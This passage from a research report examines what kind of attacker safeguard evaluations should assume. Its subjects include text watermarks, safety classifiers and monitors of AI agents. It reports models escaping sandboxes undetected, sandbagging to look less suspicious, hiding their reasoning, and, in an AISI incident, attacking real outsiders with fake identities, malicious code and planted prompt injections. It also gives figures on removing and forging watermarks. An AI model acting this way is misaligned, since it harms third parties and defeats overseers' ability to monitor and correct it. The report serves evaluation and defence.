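| Unigram, 500 tokens | 37.3% | 78.5% | 49.8% |
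| EWD, 1,500 tokens | 11.5% | 73.0% | 10.3% |
| EWD, 500 tokens | 31.3% | 93.3% | 71.0% |
| KGW variant, 1,500 tokens | 50.8% | 77.0% | 61.8% |
| KGW variant, 500 tokens | 58.8% | 89.8% | 86.8% |

The gap between 98.5% and 6.75% is by far the largest in the table. On the shorter texts with the KGW variant, training a small model gave only a three-point advantage over using GPT-4o.

### General capability and trained skill

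GPT-4o did not beat every small model, so general capability alone does not determine how strong an attacker is. Among untrained models, capability did help against most schemes. On long KGW texts, success rose from 6.0% with a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 46.8% with an 8-billion-parameter one and 49.3% with GPT-4o. On long Unigram texts, capability made almost no difference, with the smallest model succeeding 5.0% of the time and GPT-4o 6.75%.

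Training mattered more than these differences. After training, even the smallest model beat GPT-4o on all six watermarks in the main comparison of 1,500-token texts. General capability is a reasonable guide to an attacker's strength only among attackers that use the same method without special training. The small attacker that Yin and colleagues trained for prompt injection supports the same conclusion.

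The comparison may be somewhat unfair to GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues report that letting a 4-billion-parameter model reason before it rewrote a text raised its success on one scheme from 39.3% to 76.0%, without any training. The main comparison tests GPT-4o in only one set-up, so better elicitation might have raised its score too. GPT-4o is also an old model.

Evaluators will find it hard to rank attackers by model alone, because a red team with a frontier model could be weaker than one with a 3-billion-parameter model and six GPU hours. Six GPU hours cost $18 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier, so almost any attacker with the skill to train a model could afford them.

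### Random edits and ordinary rewriting

Tests that use random word changes still make watermarks look much stronger than they are. *VOW* (2026) introduces a watermark and compares it with several others under a synonym attack that replaces 30% of eligible words. Given enough text, detectors for most schemes caught more than 85% of marked texts at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. After an ordinary paraphrase by GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-5.6 Luna, none of the schemes remained reliably detectable. Detection of the new watermark fell below 10%, so the paper limits its claims to largely unedited text.

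The older GPT-3.5 was already strong enough here, so a better assisting model could add little. Longer texts might have revealed a difference between the two models, as they did between the attackers in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, show how the ranking of attacks can change when quality counts. Their benchmark sorts attacks by the access they need and reports both the raw removal rate and the share of texts that lose the mark and also pass an automated quality check. For KGW on text from a Llama model, the results include:

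| Attack | Mark removed | Mark removed and quality acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| SIRA, which rewrites suspicious passages | 82% | 42% |
| Ordinary rewriting by a language model | 67% | 57% |
| SA, which sees the target model's token scores | 46% | 26% |

SIRA had the highest average removal rate on the benchmark's main dataset, but ordinary rewriting did best on average when text quality was counted too. SA had more access than either and did worst. In a separate test, some attackers first gathered information about how KGW favours certain words, and they also often did worse than ordinary rewriting. Extra access increases what an attacker could achieve, but a particular attack may make poor use of it.

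*Vaporizer* (2026) found that paraphrasing with a neural model was the most effective way to remove a watermark while preserving quality. Anyone with a chatbot can do this, including a typical student, so it seems a sensible minimum for a robustness test. Testing only against synonym swaps assumes a less capable attacker.

### Attackers who can consult the detector

Most providers keep their detectors private because attackers could use them to check their work. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured how much this access is worth. The figures below are for a scheme equivalent to TextSeal, with the whole key behind the detector:

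| What the detector reveals | Removal by rewriting | Removal by changing 10% of words | Forgery by changing 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.0% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| A yes-or-no verdict | 92.9% | 8.4% | 0.1% |
| A score for every token | 99.5% | 97.8% | 48.3% |

A detector's yes-or-no verdict helps an attacker remove a watermark mainly because the attacker knows when to stop, which limits the damage to the text. Access to token scores makes even a weak removal method almost unbeatable. The scores matter even more for forgery, which rarely succeeded without them. A detector that reports only an overall probability is nearly as risky as one that reports token scores, because an attacker can estimate the scores from changes in that probability.

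*VOW* provides evidence that detailed answers from a detector help an attacker. When a detector answered questions about individual pairs of tokens, the attacker forged the new watermark in all 1,000 texts, using about 450 queries for each.

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise in which the provider splits the watermark between two keys and publishes a detector for only one of them. An attacker who relies on the public detector will disturb the public half of the signal more than the private half. The provider can then test for tampering by comparing the two scores:

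$$T = S_{\text{public}} - S_{\text{private}}$$

In untouched text $T$ should be close to zero. A large positive value suggests forgery and a large negative one suggests removal.

This caught most attackers who didn't know about the comparison. Adaptive attackers, who deliberately limited the imbalance, did much better. When they had token scores from the public detector, their best forgery attack got past both of the provider's checks 44.7% of the time. The split therefore reduces the risk of publishing a detector, but a provider that expects determined forgers would be safer revealing only the verdict.

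### Image watermarks

The impossibility argument applies to images too, with small patches in place of words. Zhang and colleagues removed two image watermarks with 100 small changes per image. For one of them, Stable Signature, the average p-value (the probability of so strong a signal arising by chance) rose from about 0.000006 to 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off. The researchers call these results preliminary because the attacker's model was not much weaker than the target.

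Those tests date from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current image watermarks. More recent work has looked for signs that a watermark was removed. Milis and colleagues compare their two-stage check to one that Evennou and Kijak proposed for images in 2026. Such a check could help when an attacker erases the mark but leaves evidence of the removal.

### The attacker in the EU's code on marking

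The European Commission published its Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content on 10 June 2026. Independent experts wrote it to help companies comply with Article 50 of the EU's AI Act (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). It is separate from the code for general-purpose AI models, which precisely defines a thief.

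According to the law firm PLMJ, the code calls for an imperceptible watermark that is difficult to remove. That wording doesn't specify how capable an attacker the watermark must withstand. Most of the schemes in *VOW* would meet the requirement against an attacker who only swapped synonyms, but none would against one who asked a chatbot for a paraphrase.

Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) reports that the code treats no single technique as sufficient and asks for at least two layers of marking where necessary, such as a watermark and metadata. An attacker who copies plain text into a new document leaves the metadata behind, so metadata may add little protection for text. PLMJ notes that the code describes logging, in which the provider keeps a record of outputs, as more suitable for text than for images or sound.

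The code also expects providers to offer detection tools to users, researchers, media organisations and others, according to Jones Day. An attacker could easily be one of those users, so evaluators of watermarks under the code should assume that the attacker can get at least a yes-or-no verdict, plus any other information the provider's tool reveals.

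## Monitors whose adversary is the monitored model

Evaluators of classifiers and watermarks have to guess who will attack. But when a monitor watches an AI agent that might pursue its own goals, the possible attacker is a specific model that the developer already has.

Such a monitor typically reads both the agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent writes while planning them, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that the monitor should also catch honest mistakes. The agent isn't trying to hide these, so testing for them needs no adversary.

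### An attacker fixed by the deployment

The deployment determines most of the six components of this attacker's capability. Its skill is the deployed model's skill, its access is whatever tools and permissions the developer gave it, and its assistance comes mostly from other copies of itself. Its budget could be very large, because a company may run the model many thousands of times a day. It probably has a low tolerance for being flagged, since one clear detection could lead the developer to investigate every other run.

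The model's knowledge of the monitor is harder to determine, because it depends on what the model has read. The public version of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, omits some of the monitor's weaknesses to keep them out of future training data.

Someone attacking a public chatbot gets stronger whenever anyone releases a better model, but a deployed agent's capability changes mostly when its developer replaces it or gives it something new, such as memory that lasts between tasks. An evaluator can therefore match the red team to a known capability level. A red team below that level tests the monitor against a weaker attacker than the real one.

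In AISI's December tests, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox (an environment that restricts what an agent can reach) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A developer who had tested this monitor only with the earlier models would have expected it to miss less than a third as many escapes.

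The trend isn't perfectly smooth. The newest model in the tests, which AISI identifies only as DERWENT, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

### Why the red team should be at least as capable

Clymer and colleagues required red-teamers to be more competent than the novice in their threat model, and the same reasoning applies here. The monitor's miss rate in the test is an upper bound on its miss rate in deployment if the red team is at least as capable as the monitored model on every component, but not if the red team is weaker.

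An evaluator can meet the condition by telling the monitored model to attack the monitor, but only if the model has the particular skills an attack needs, uses them when asked, and behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. All three are doubtful for current models.

### General capability and the skill of going unnoticed

A model can be excellent at software engineering but poor at acting in secret. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on SHADE-Arena, where an agent has to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. When the model reasoned at length, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, which is low but higher than the roughly 0% that earlier models managed.

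Anthropic also told the model to attempt a side task only if it was confident of staying hidden. With the best version of this instruction, it attempted only one SHADE-Arena task and succeeded about 35% of the time. On a second benchmark, the same instruction made it less successful, so it probably couldn't generally tell good opportunities from bad ones.

People found weaknesses that the models did not. A staff member of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitor. The later version of the monitor in this table reasons in writing before it reaches a verdict:

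| What the monitor examined | Flagged by earlier version | Flagged by later version |
|---|---|---|
| Human attack strategies, medium effort | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| Best human attack strategy | About 0% | About 0% |
| Attacks written by a model | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

If Anthropic had used only model-written attacks, the monitor would have looked close to perfect. The model attacked poorly even though the evaluators had told it, in varying detail, about the best human strategy. A model as capable as the monitored one can therefore be a weaker red team than skilled people, so a test needs both.

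The table also suggests that a test with the best human strategy would greatly overstate what Mythos Preview could do by itself. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the monitor's most important weaknesses, and they didn't name the ones Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview wouldn't reliably exploit those weaknesses. That seems reasonable for this model, but it covers only one skill at one point in time.

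The skills a model could use to evade a monitor can improve suddenly. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning is less useful if the agent can solve hard problems without writing anything down. AISI measured this ability with mathematics problems, as 凤凰网 reports. Without showing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

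In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change, and AISI expected it to erode without effective intervention. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties monitors depend on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". A red team that was good enough in May may therefore have been inadequate by December.

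### Getting the model to try

Elicitation is unusually awkward here because the evaluator has to persuade a model to do what its developer trained it not to do. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of AISI's sandbox runs, even though AISI was testing a version with its safeguards switched off. The 45% leaves those runs out. Counting refusals as failures gives

$$0.36 \times 0.45 \approx 16\%.$$

That hardly looks worse than the earlier models' figure, although theirs leaves out refusals too. The 16% measures how often this model escapes when someone asks it to. The 45% is more useful for estimating the monitor's miss rate, but it may still be off, because the runs in which the model agreed to try could have been easier or harder than the rest.

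Anthropic tried two ways to draw out more of the model's ability on SHADE-Arena. Searching for better instructions didn't help significantly. A variant trained to comply with harmful requests did slightly worse than the original model, so refusals probably weren't lowering the scores much.

The most thorough method would be to fine-tune the model on the task itself. Anthropic chose not to, reasoning that training a model directly against a monitor that reads its reasoning would produce unrealistically good results. The evaluator would be measuring a skill that the training had created and the deployed model doesn't have. Anthropic thinks it would be better to train the hidden goal into the model instead of stating it in the instructions. A goal stated in the instructions may be harder to keep secret, and it makes the test look artificial.

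Even a model that agrees to attack may sandbag, or deliberately underperform. In a separate test of AI research ability, Mythos Preview had several unfairly good answers available and chose a worse-scoring one to look less suspicious. Anthropic thinks sandbagging on the side tasks is unlikely, partly because scores rose at a plausible rate from one generation of models to the next. But it was only "moderately confident" that sandbagging had not undermined its tests, and "less confident than for previous models".

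Careful preparation of attacks can matter as much as the choice of attacker. In November 2026, AISI reported that one monitor's miss rate rose from under 1% to as much as 23% when only the preparation changed.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes two ways it can spoil a result: on a capability test, a model may hide dangerous abilities, and on a test of its behaviour, it may appear more honest and cooperative than it is.

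These two effects matter for different parts of a risk estimate. Anthropic assesses separately whether a model would attempt harm and whether the attempt would succeed:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}).$$

A test with a simulated adversary estimates the second factor, and that estimate would be too low if the model hid its ability. Estimates of the first factor depend on watching how the model behaves when it isn't told to misbehave. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, those estimates would also be too low.

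In AISI's tests, the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suppose an evaluator watches such a model in 1,000 runs and sees no misbehaviour. If all the runs are informative, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. If only the 40 runs in which the model did not consider this are informative, the limit rises to about 7%. The higher limit is a worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or changing what it does.

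Anthropic's audits try to measure whether suspicion affects behaviour. A model with access to the target's internal states looks for signs of test awareness, and a judge scores whether that awareness shaped a real choice. The forum writer cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the judge found such an effect in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The 43% is lower than AISI's 96% at least partly because Anthropic's standard is stricter, and the tests also differed.

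cheema objects that neither the size nor the direction of the effect is clear from Anthropic's results. Anthropic does acknowledge that evaluation awareness lowers its confidence. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Anthropic says the model's frequent suspicion makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

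It is uncertain whether models behave better or worse when they suspect a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Suspecting a test can therefore go along with worse behaviour, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment anyway.

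Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being evaluated.

Removing the runs in which a model mentions a test can still leave runs in which it recognized the test without saying so. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 describes evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". Researchers can also suppress the internal signals associated with being tested and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, but its deception and power-seeking changed little.

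For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied mainly on monitored use by its own staff, where the model has no test to recognise, and concluded that evaluation awareness posed a low risk to its assessment. This is the best evidence available, but a clean record is weaker evidence if the monitor misses the best attacks, because the record would not include them.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, makes a similar objection to Anthropic's August 2026 assessment that its models probably lack strong covert abilities. He thinks this is probably true for now, but points out that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with such abilities might recognise. He also notes that Anthropic had run an evaluation in which the AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and didn't notice until a large review after problems at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself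 lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

### Whether a fully hostile adversary is too pessimistic

A red team that combines the best model, the best human strategies and complete hostility doesn't resemble any model now in use. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos Preview had coherent harmful goals, and Mythos 5.2 refused most of AISI's requests to escape. If a model attempted something harmful on one run in a million and the monitor missed 45% of attempts, about one run in 2.2 million would contain an undetected attempt. Treating the 45% as the risk of an ordinary run would overstate that risk by a factor of a million.

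The usual reply is that conservative assumptions leave a margin for error. Nobody can currently verify a rate of one in a million, especially in a model that nearly always considers that it might be in a test, and the next model may be more capable. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's claims in its August assessment implied that the risk was very low, but Anthropic left such a margin and rated the risk as low because it was uncertain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 links that uncertainty to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

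Assuming a hostile attacker affects the risk estimate differently from assuming a more capable one. A miss rate describes only what happens once a model attacks, so measuring it with a hostile adversary does not overstate the risk, provided the evaluator reports it as a conditional rate. Assuming more skill than the deployed model has overstates the present risk, but it gives the developer time to prepare for more skilled models. That may not be much time, since the rate of unnoticed escapes in AISI's weakest sandbox at least tripled between the earlier models and Mythos 5.2.

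Anthropic's later monitor caught more of the human strategies than the earlier one, but it also flagged about three times as much ordinary traffic. Neither version provided any margin against the best human strategy. Anthropic's case for Mythos Preview depends on the model not finding or reliably using that strategy, so Anthropic would need to repeat the test for every more capable model it deploys.

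## Whether evaluations should assume frontier-model assistance

The argument for assuming that attackers have a frontier model's help depends on three claims:

1. Attackers will have help at or near the frontier for at least part of the time that the safeguard is in use.
2. The help will make their attacks more successful.
3. Testing against an attacker who is too weak costs more than testing against one who is too strong.

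If attackers can't get help from a frontier model, or that help is no use against a particular safeguard, assuming they have it makes the test harder but no more realistic. If assuming help that attackers lack is as harmful as leaving out help they have, evaluators should assume whichever attacker is more likely.

### How long attackers wait for an equal model

A provider can monitor and ban people who use its public model, but not people who run an open-weight model themselves. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones therefore roughly measures how long attackers have to wait for unrestricted help from a model as capable as today's best closed ones.

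Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by finding when a public closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Fable 5.1. Its weights came out on 4 November 2026, so attackers waited 64 days after Fable 5.1's release for an equal they could download. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the best level attackers could download was then 93 days old, a lag of about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, but attackers can use a Chinese one.

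A three-month lag for open models is on the short side. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May that the lag on its general index had averaged four months since January. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, so the private figure may be more accurate.

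The lag in hacking ability also seems to be longer. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where an attack takes many steps, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. The lag had narrowed since 2025, when it was six to ten months for most of the year, but AISI warned that open-weight models might not reproduce the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

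By October a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, had nearly caught up with GPT-5.5. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5, 165 for Mythos Preview and 171 for the best closed models at the time. Barry converts these results into a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

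A developer can also widen the lag in one subject on purpose. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking ability before it released the weights. The previous model, Kimi K3, was already weak in this area, scoring 32.2% in a British and American test in which the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). It isn't clear whether someone could restore the missing ability with more training. In a study of open-weight protein models, AISI found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data was effective but might not withstand fine-tuning.

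The lag matters for a safeguard that stays in use for a year. If the red team had help from the best public closed model on the day of the test, and the lag is $L$ months, attackers can download an equally capable model for the last $12 - L$ months of that year.

| Basis for the lag | Lag in months | Months out of 12 with an equal open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Raschka | About 3 | 9 |
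| General ability, Epoch AI | 4 | 8 |
| Hacking, AISI | 4 to 7 | 5 to 8 |
| Hacking, Barry | 6 to 7 | 5 to 6 |

So for the final five to nine months, even a red team that had the best public model on the first day would be no better equipped than an attacker with a downloaded model. With the longer lag on private benchmarks, that period would be two to four months. A red team that used the best open-weight model would fall behind as soon as a better one came out.

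None of these indices measures skill at defeating safeguards. The closest evidence comes from the swarm experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, in which the best open-weight attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon far less often than Argon did against itself. Attackers will probably have near-frontier general ability for most of the time a safeguard is in use, but their ability to attack safeguards could lag further behind.

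### What the help is worth

The same swarm experiments are the best evidence that better models make attacks more successful. The evidence is weaker for human attackers because there is no comparable trial with them. How much a better model helps also depends on the safeguard. A frontier model adds little against a watermark that GPT-3.5 can already remove by paraphrasing.

The price of the help matters as well as its quality. AISI estimates that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. The novice with a $30,000 budget in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues could pay for about 350 runs with Opus, 650 with GLM or 25,000 with DeepSeek. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working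 attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone with a modest budget can now try to buy this kind of specialist work, although attacking a browser isn't the same as attacking an AI safeguard.

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that cheap AI help undermines the assumption of "attacker scarcity". Sophisticated attacks used to need rare experts, so most organisations could expect few of them. Irregular has an interest in this conclusion because its business is testing AI models' hacking skills, but arithmetic supports it. If ten experts each have an independent 1% chance of beating a safeguard, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If AI help gives 200 people the same independent 1% chance, that rises to about 87%.

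The attack success rate per attacker is 1% in both cases, so a red-team exercise wouldn't reveal the difference. By increasing the number of attackers, AI assistance can make a safeguard much more likely to fail even if no attacker is better than today's experts. An evaluator who considers only the best attacker's skill would miss this.

### Which mistake costs more

Let $q$ be the probability that attackers have frontier-model assistance. Let $U$ be the cost of preparing for unassisted attackers when the real ones have help, and $O$ the cost of preparing for assisted attackers when the real ones have none. If a correct assumption costs nothing extra, it is better to assume assistance when $qU > (1-q)O$, which is the same as

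$$q > \frac{O}{O+U}.$$

If underestimating attackers is nine times as bad as overestimating them, the developer should assume they have frontier-model assistance once the probability of that exceeds 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

$U$ is potentially enormous for a classifier that guards information about biological weapons, while the two losses are much closer for a watermark on school essays. The difference also depends on whether the developer can correct a mistake. A company that runs its own model can retrain a classifier, ban accounts or withdraw the model. As AISI points out, a developer who has released a model's weights loses these options permanently, so underestimating attackers is especially harmful just before such a release.

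Overestimating attackers can, most obviously, cause false refusals and delay, but there is little public evidence about either. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that when Anthropic's Fable detects a cybersecurity query, it passes the query to a less capable model, and that Anthropic keeps Fable queries for 30 days to look for misuse. Someone with a legitimate security question may therefore get a worse answer and less privacy. It is unknown how often this happens or how much of it results from assuming a very strong attacker.

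The successor to Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers suggests that a safeguard can be stronger without refusing more. A developer can also run a demanding test without making the safeguard stricter. For example, it could learn that assisted attackers succeed 30% of the time, decide that such attackers are too rare to justify more refusals, and publish both the figure and the reason.

The delay from simulating frontier-model assistance depends on how the evaluator does it. Irregular's evaluations of new models typically take 48 to 72 hours, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Adding an existing model to a red team's tools could fit that schedule. Training a new attacker against the finished safeguard would take much longer and might well delay a release.

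### What attackers did in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of real misuse. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, influence campaigns, fraud, conventional weapons and biological misuse. The people involved used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Only one case involved the more capable Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers without permission.

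This could mean that real attackers don't need the best model, but there are other explanations. Raschka dates Fable 5's public release to June, so attackers had less than three months to misuse it before the period ended. Fable's safeguards may also have stopped them, or they may have used it without Anthropic noticing. Anthropic can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. Anthropic says the cases are its most notable and novel, not typical misuse, so they can't show how common any kind of attacker is.

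CyberScoop reports that, according to Anthropic, AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes the pattern as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Both fit Irregular's argument that AI increases the number of people who can carry out a skilled attack.

These findings show that attackers use AI against people and computer systems, but they are only indirect evidence for the assumption that attackers use one AI model to defeat another's safeguards. A criminal who already uses a model to write phishing emails could easily ask it to reword a blocked request, but a provider might see only the reworded request and be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Public threat reports are therefore unlikely to show how common this practice is, and the absence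 of such cases from them is weak evidence that it is rare.

### Easier routes and refusals

Most attackers probably do whatever is easiest. Once an open-weight model without safeguards is as capable as the target, someone who wants harmful information may ask that model instead of attacking the target. The safeguard then matters only for attackers whose own model is worse than the target, as with watermark removal. In the 12-month example, this would make the last five to nine months largely irrelevant.

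That conclusion holds only if the safeguard keeps protecting the same model. Developers often put a newer model behind an existing classifier, which gives attackers a reason to keep attacking the classifier. An open-weight model can also match the target in general ability but lag in the dangerous subject, as Moonshot intended with K3.1 Pro. The argument fails altogether for prompt injection, because a thief who wants the data in someone's email can't get it from a downloaded model and has to attack that person's assistant.

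Even if few attackers would take the harder route, the others can copy a universal jailbreak once one capable person has found and shared it. The typical attacker is a good guide to how many people will copy an attack, but whether there will be an attack to copy depends more on the most capable attackers.

Another objection, that public models refuse to help with attacks, applies much less to open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with both harmless and harmful uses. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but repeating the request a few times overcame the refusals. The objection is stronger for closed models such as Fable, where detected hacking queries go to a weaker model.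 An evaluator could reasonably give the simulated attacker an open-weight model without refusals and a closed model with its safeguards on.

The strongest attackers in published tests often have privileges that no outsider would. GPT-Red, for instance, could sometimes see everything the defending model did after an attack, so presenting its success rate as a forecast of real attacks would be misleading. This is a reason to limit the simulated attacker's access, but it has little bearing on whether to give the attacker a capable model. Yin and colleagues had only public access to GPT-5.6, but they still trained a small open-weight attacker that often beat two versions of it.

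### The incident at the AI Security Institute

A strong simulated attacker can also do real damage. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking evaluation in July 2026 in which seven models made 122 runs on two simulated networks. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems and stopped the evaluation within about an hour. AISI later found that agents in 10 of the runs had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

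Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions against outsiders, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The runs weren't independent, though, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also attempted prompt injection on the open internet without anyone telling them to, by planting hidden instructions where they expected other AI systems to read them. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it.

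AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' hacking classifiers to reproduce what a capable human attacker could do. These conditions made the simulated attacker realistic, but they also let it reach real victims without escaping from the test environment. Other causes were that some instructions wrongly implied the task had no solution within the rules, and that nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

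AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its containment became outdated, as a safeguard test can. In *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026), Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that detecting such incidents afterwards is not enough.

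AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations, then announced on 1 October in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluation activity could resume, with tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during each run and changes to test design. However, AISI had reported a few days earlier that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models.

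Restricting internet access makes a test safer but leaves the simulated attacker with fewer tools than a real one. In Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), some security experts argue that isolating models makes it harder to learn what they can do. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, suggests that some models may need controlled access to realistic online environments. Irregular has a stake in this debate because its own configuration mistakes let models reach the internet during tests.

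Blocking internet access reduces realism most in tests of hacking, where an attacker might need to download software or look up a newly published weakness. Evaluators can supply local copies of common tools, but not everything an attacker might find online. A red team testing a chatbot's classifier needs little more than a connection to the chatbot, so blocking the rest of the internet should matter less. In either case, the evaluator should list the missing tools next to the result.

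### One attacker or a ladder

An evaluator who assumes one worst-case attacker avoids testing against someone too weak. But AISI's record of jailbreaks suggests that almost every safeguard fails against such an attacker, so the result gives a developer no reason to prefer one safeguard to another. Measuring how much effort the attacker needed would be more useful.

Testing against the most likely attacker takes fewer resources and better reflects ordinary misuse. But evaluators have to identify that attacker from reports that cover only detected cases on one company's service, and the most likely attacker can change when the next open-weight model is released. An unlikely attacker may also account for most of the expected harm.

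A ladder of attackers avoids having to choose only one. The evaluator tests the same safeguard against several attackers, reports a result for each, and states what would make that result out of date. One possible ladder for a content classifier is:

| Attacker | Retest when |
|---|---|
| A novice who copies published jailbreaks | A new jailbreak spreads |
| The same novice with the best open-weight model, its refusals removed | A stronger open-weight model appears |
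| An experienced jailbreaker who also has the best public closed model | A stronger public model appears |
| The same jailbreaker with a model trained to attack this classifier | The classifier changes, or someone publishes a better training method |

Each attacker has everything the previous one had plus something more, so the attackers are ordered from weakest to strongest. Results from a developer's internal attacker with privileged access should be reported separately from this sequence and labelled as a search for weaknesses.

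Changes between steps can be more informative than any single rate. If success rises from 1% to 20% when the novice gets an open-weight model, the safeguard depended on the novice's lack of skill, and that protection will weaken as models improve. If success stays at 1% at every step, the developer has much better grounds for confidence, provided the stronger attackers had enough time and were properly set up.

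Success rates don't measure how much each success matters. An attacker who gets one harmless paragraph past a classifier and an attacker who gets a full set of dangerous answers may both count as successful. Anthropic noted, when it proposed a framework for grading jailbreaks of Fable 5, that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. Until they agree on one, results from a ladder should include what the attackers obtained as well as how often they succeeded.

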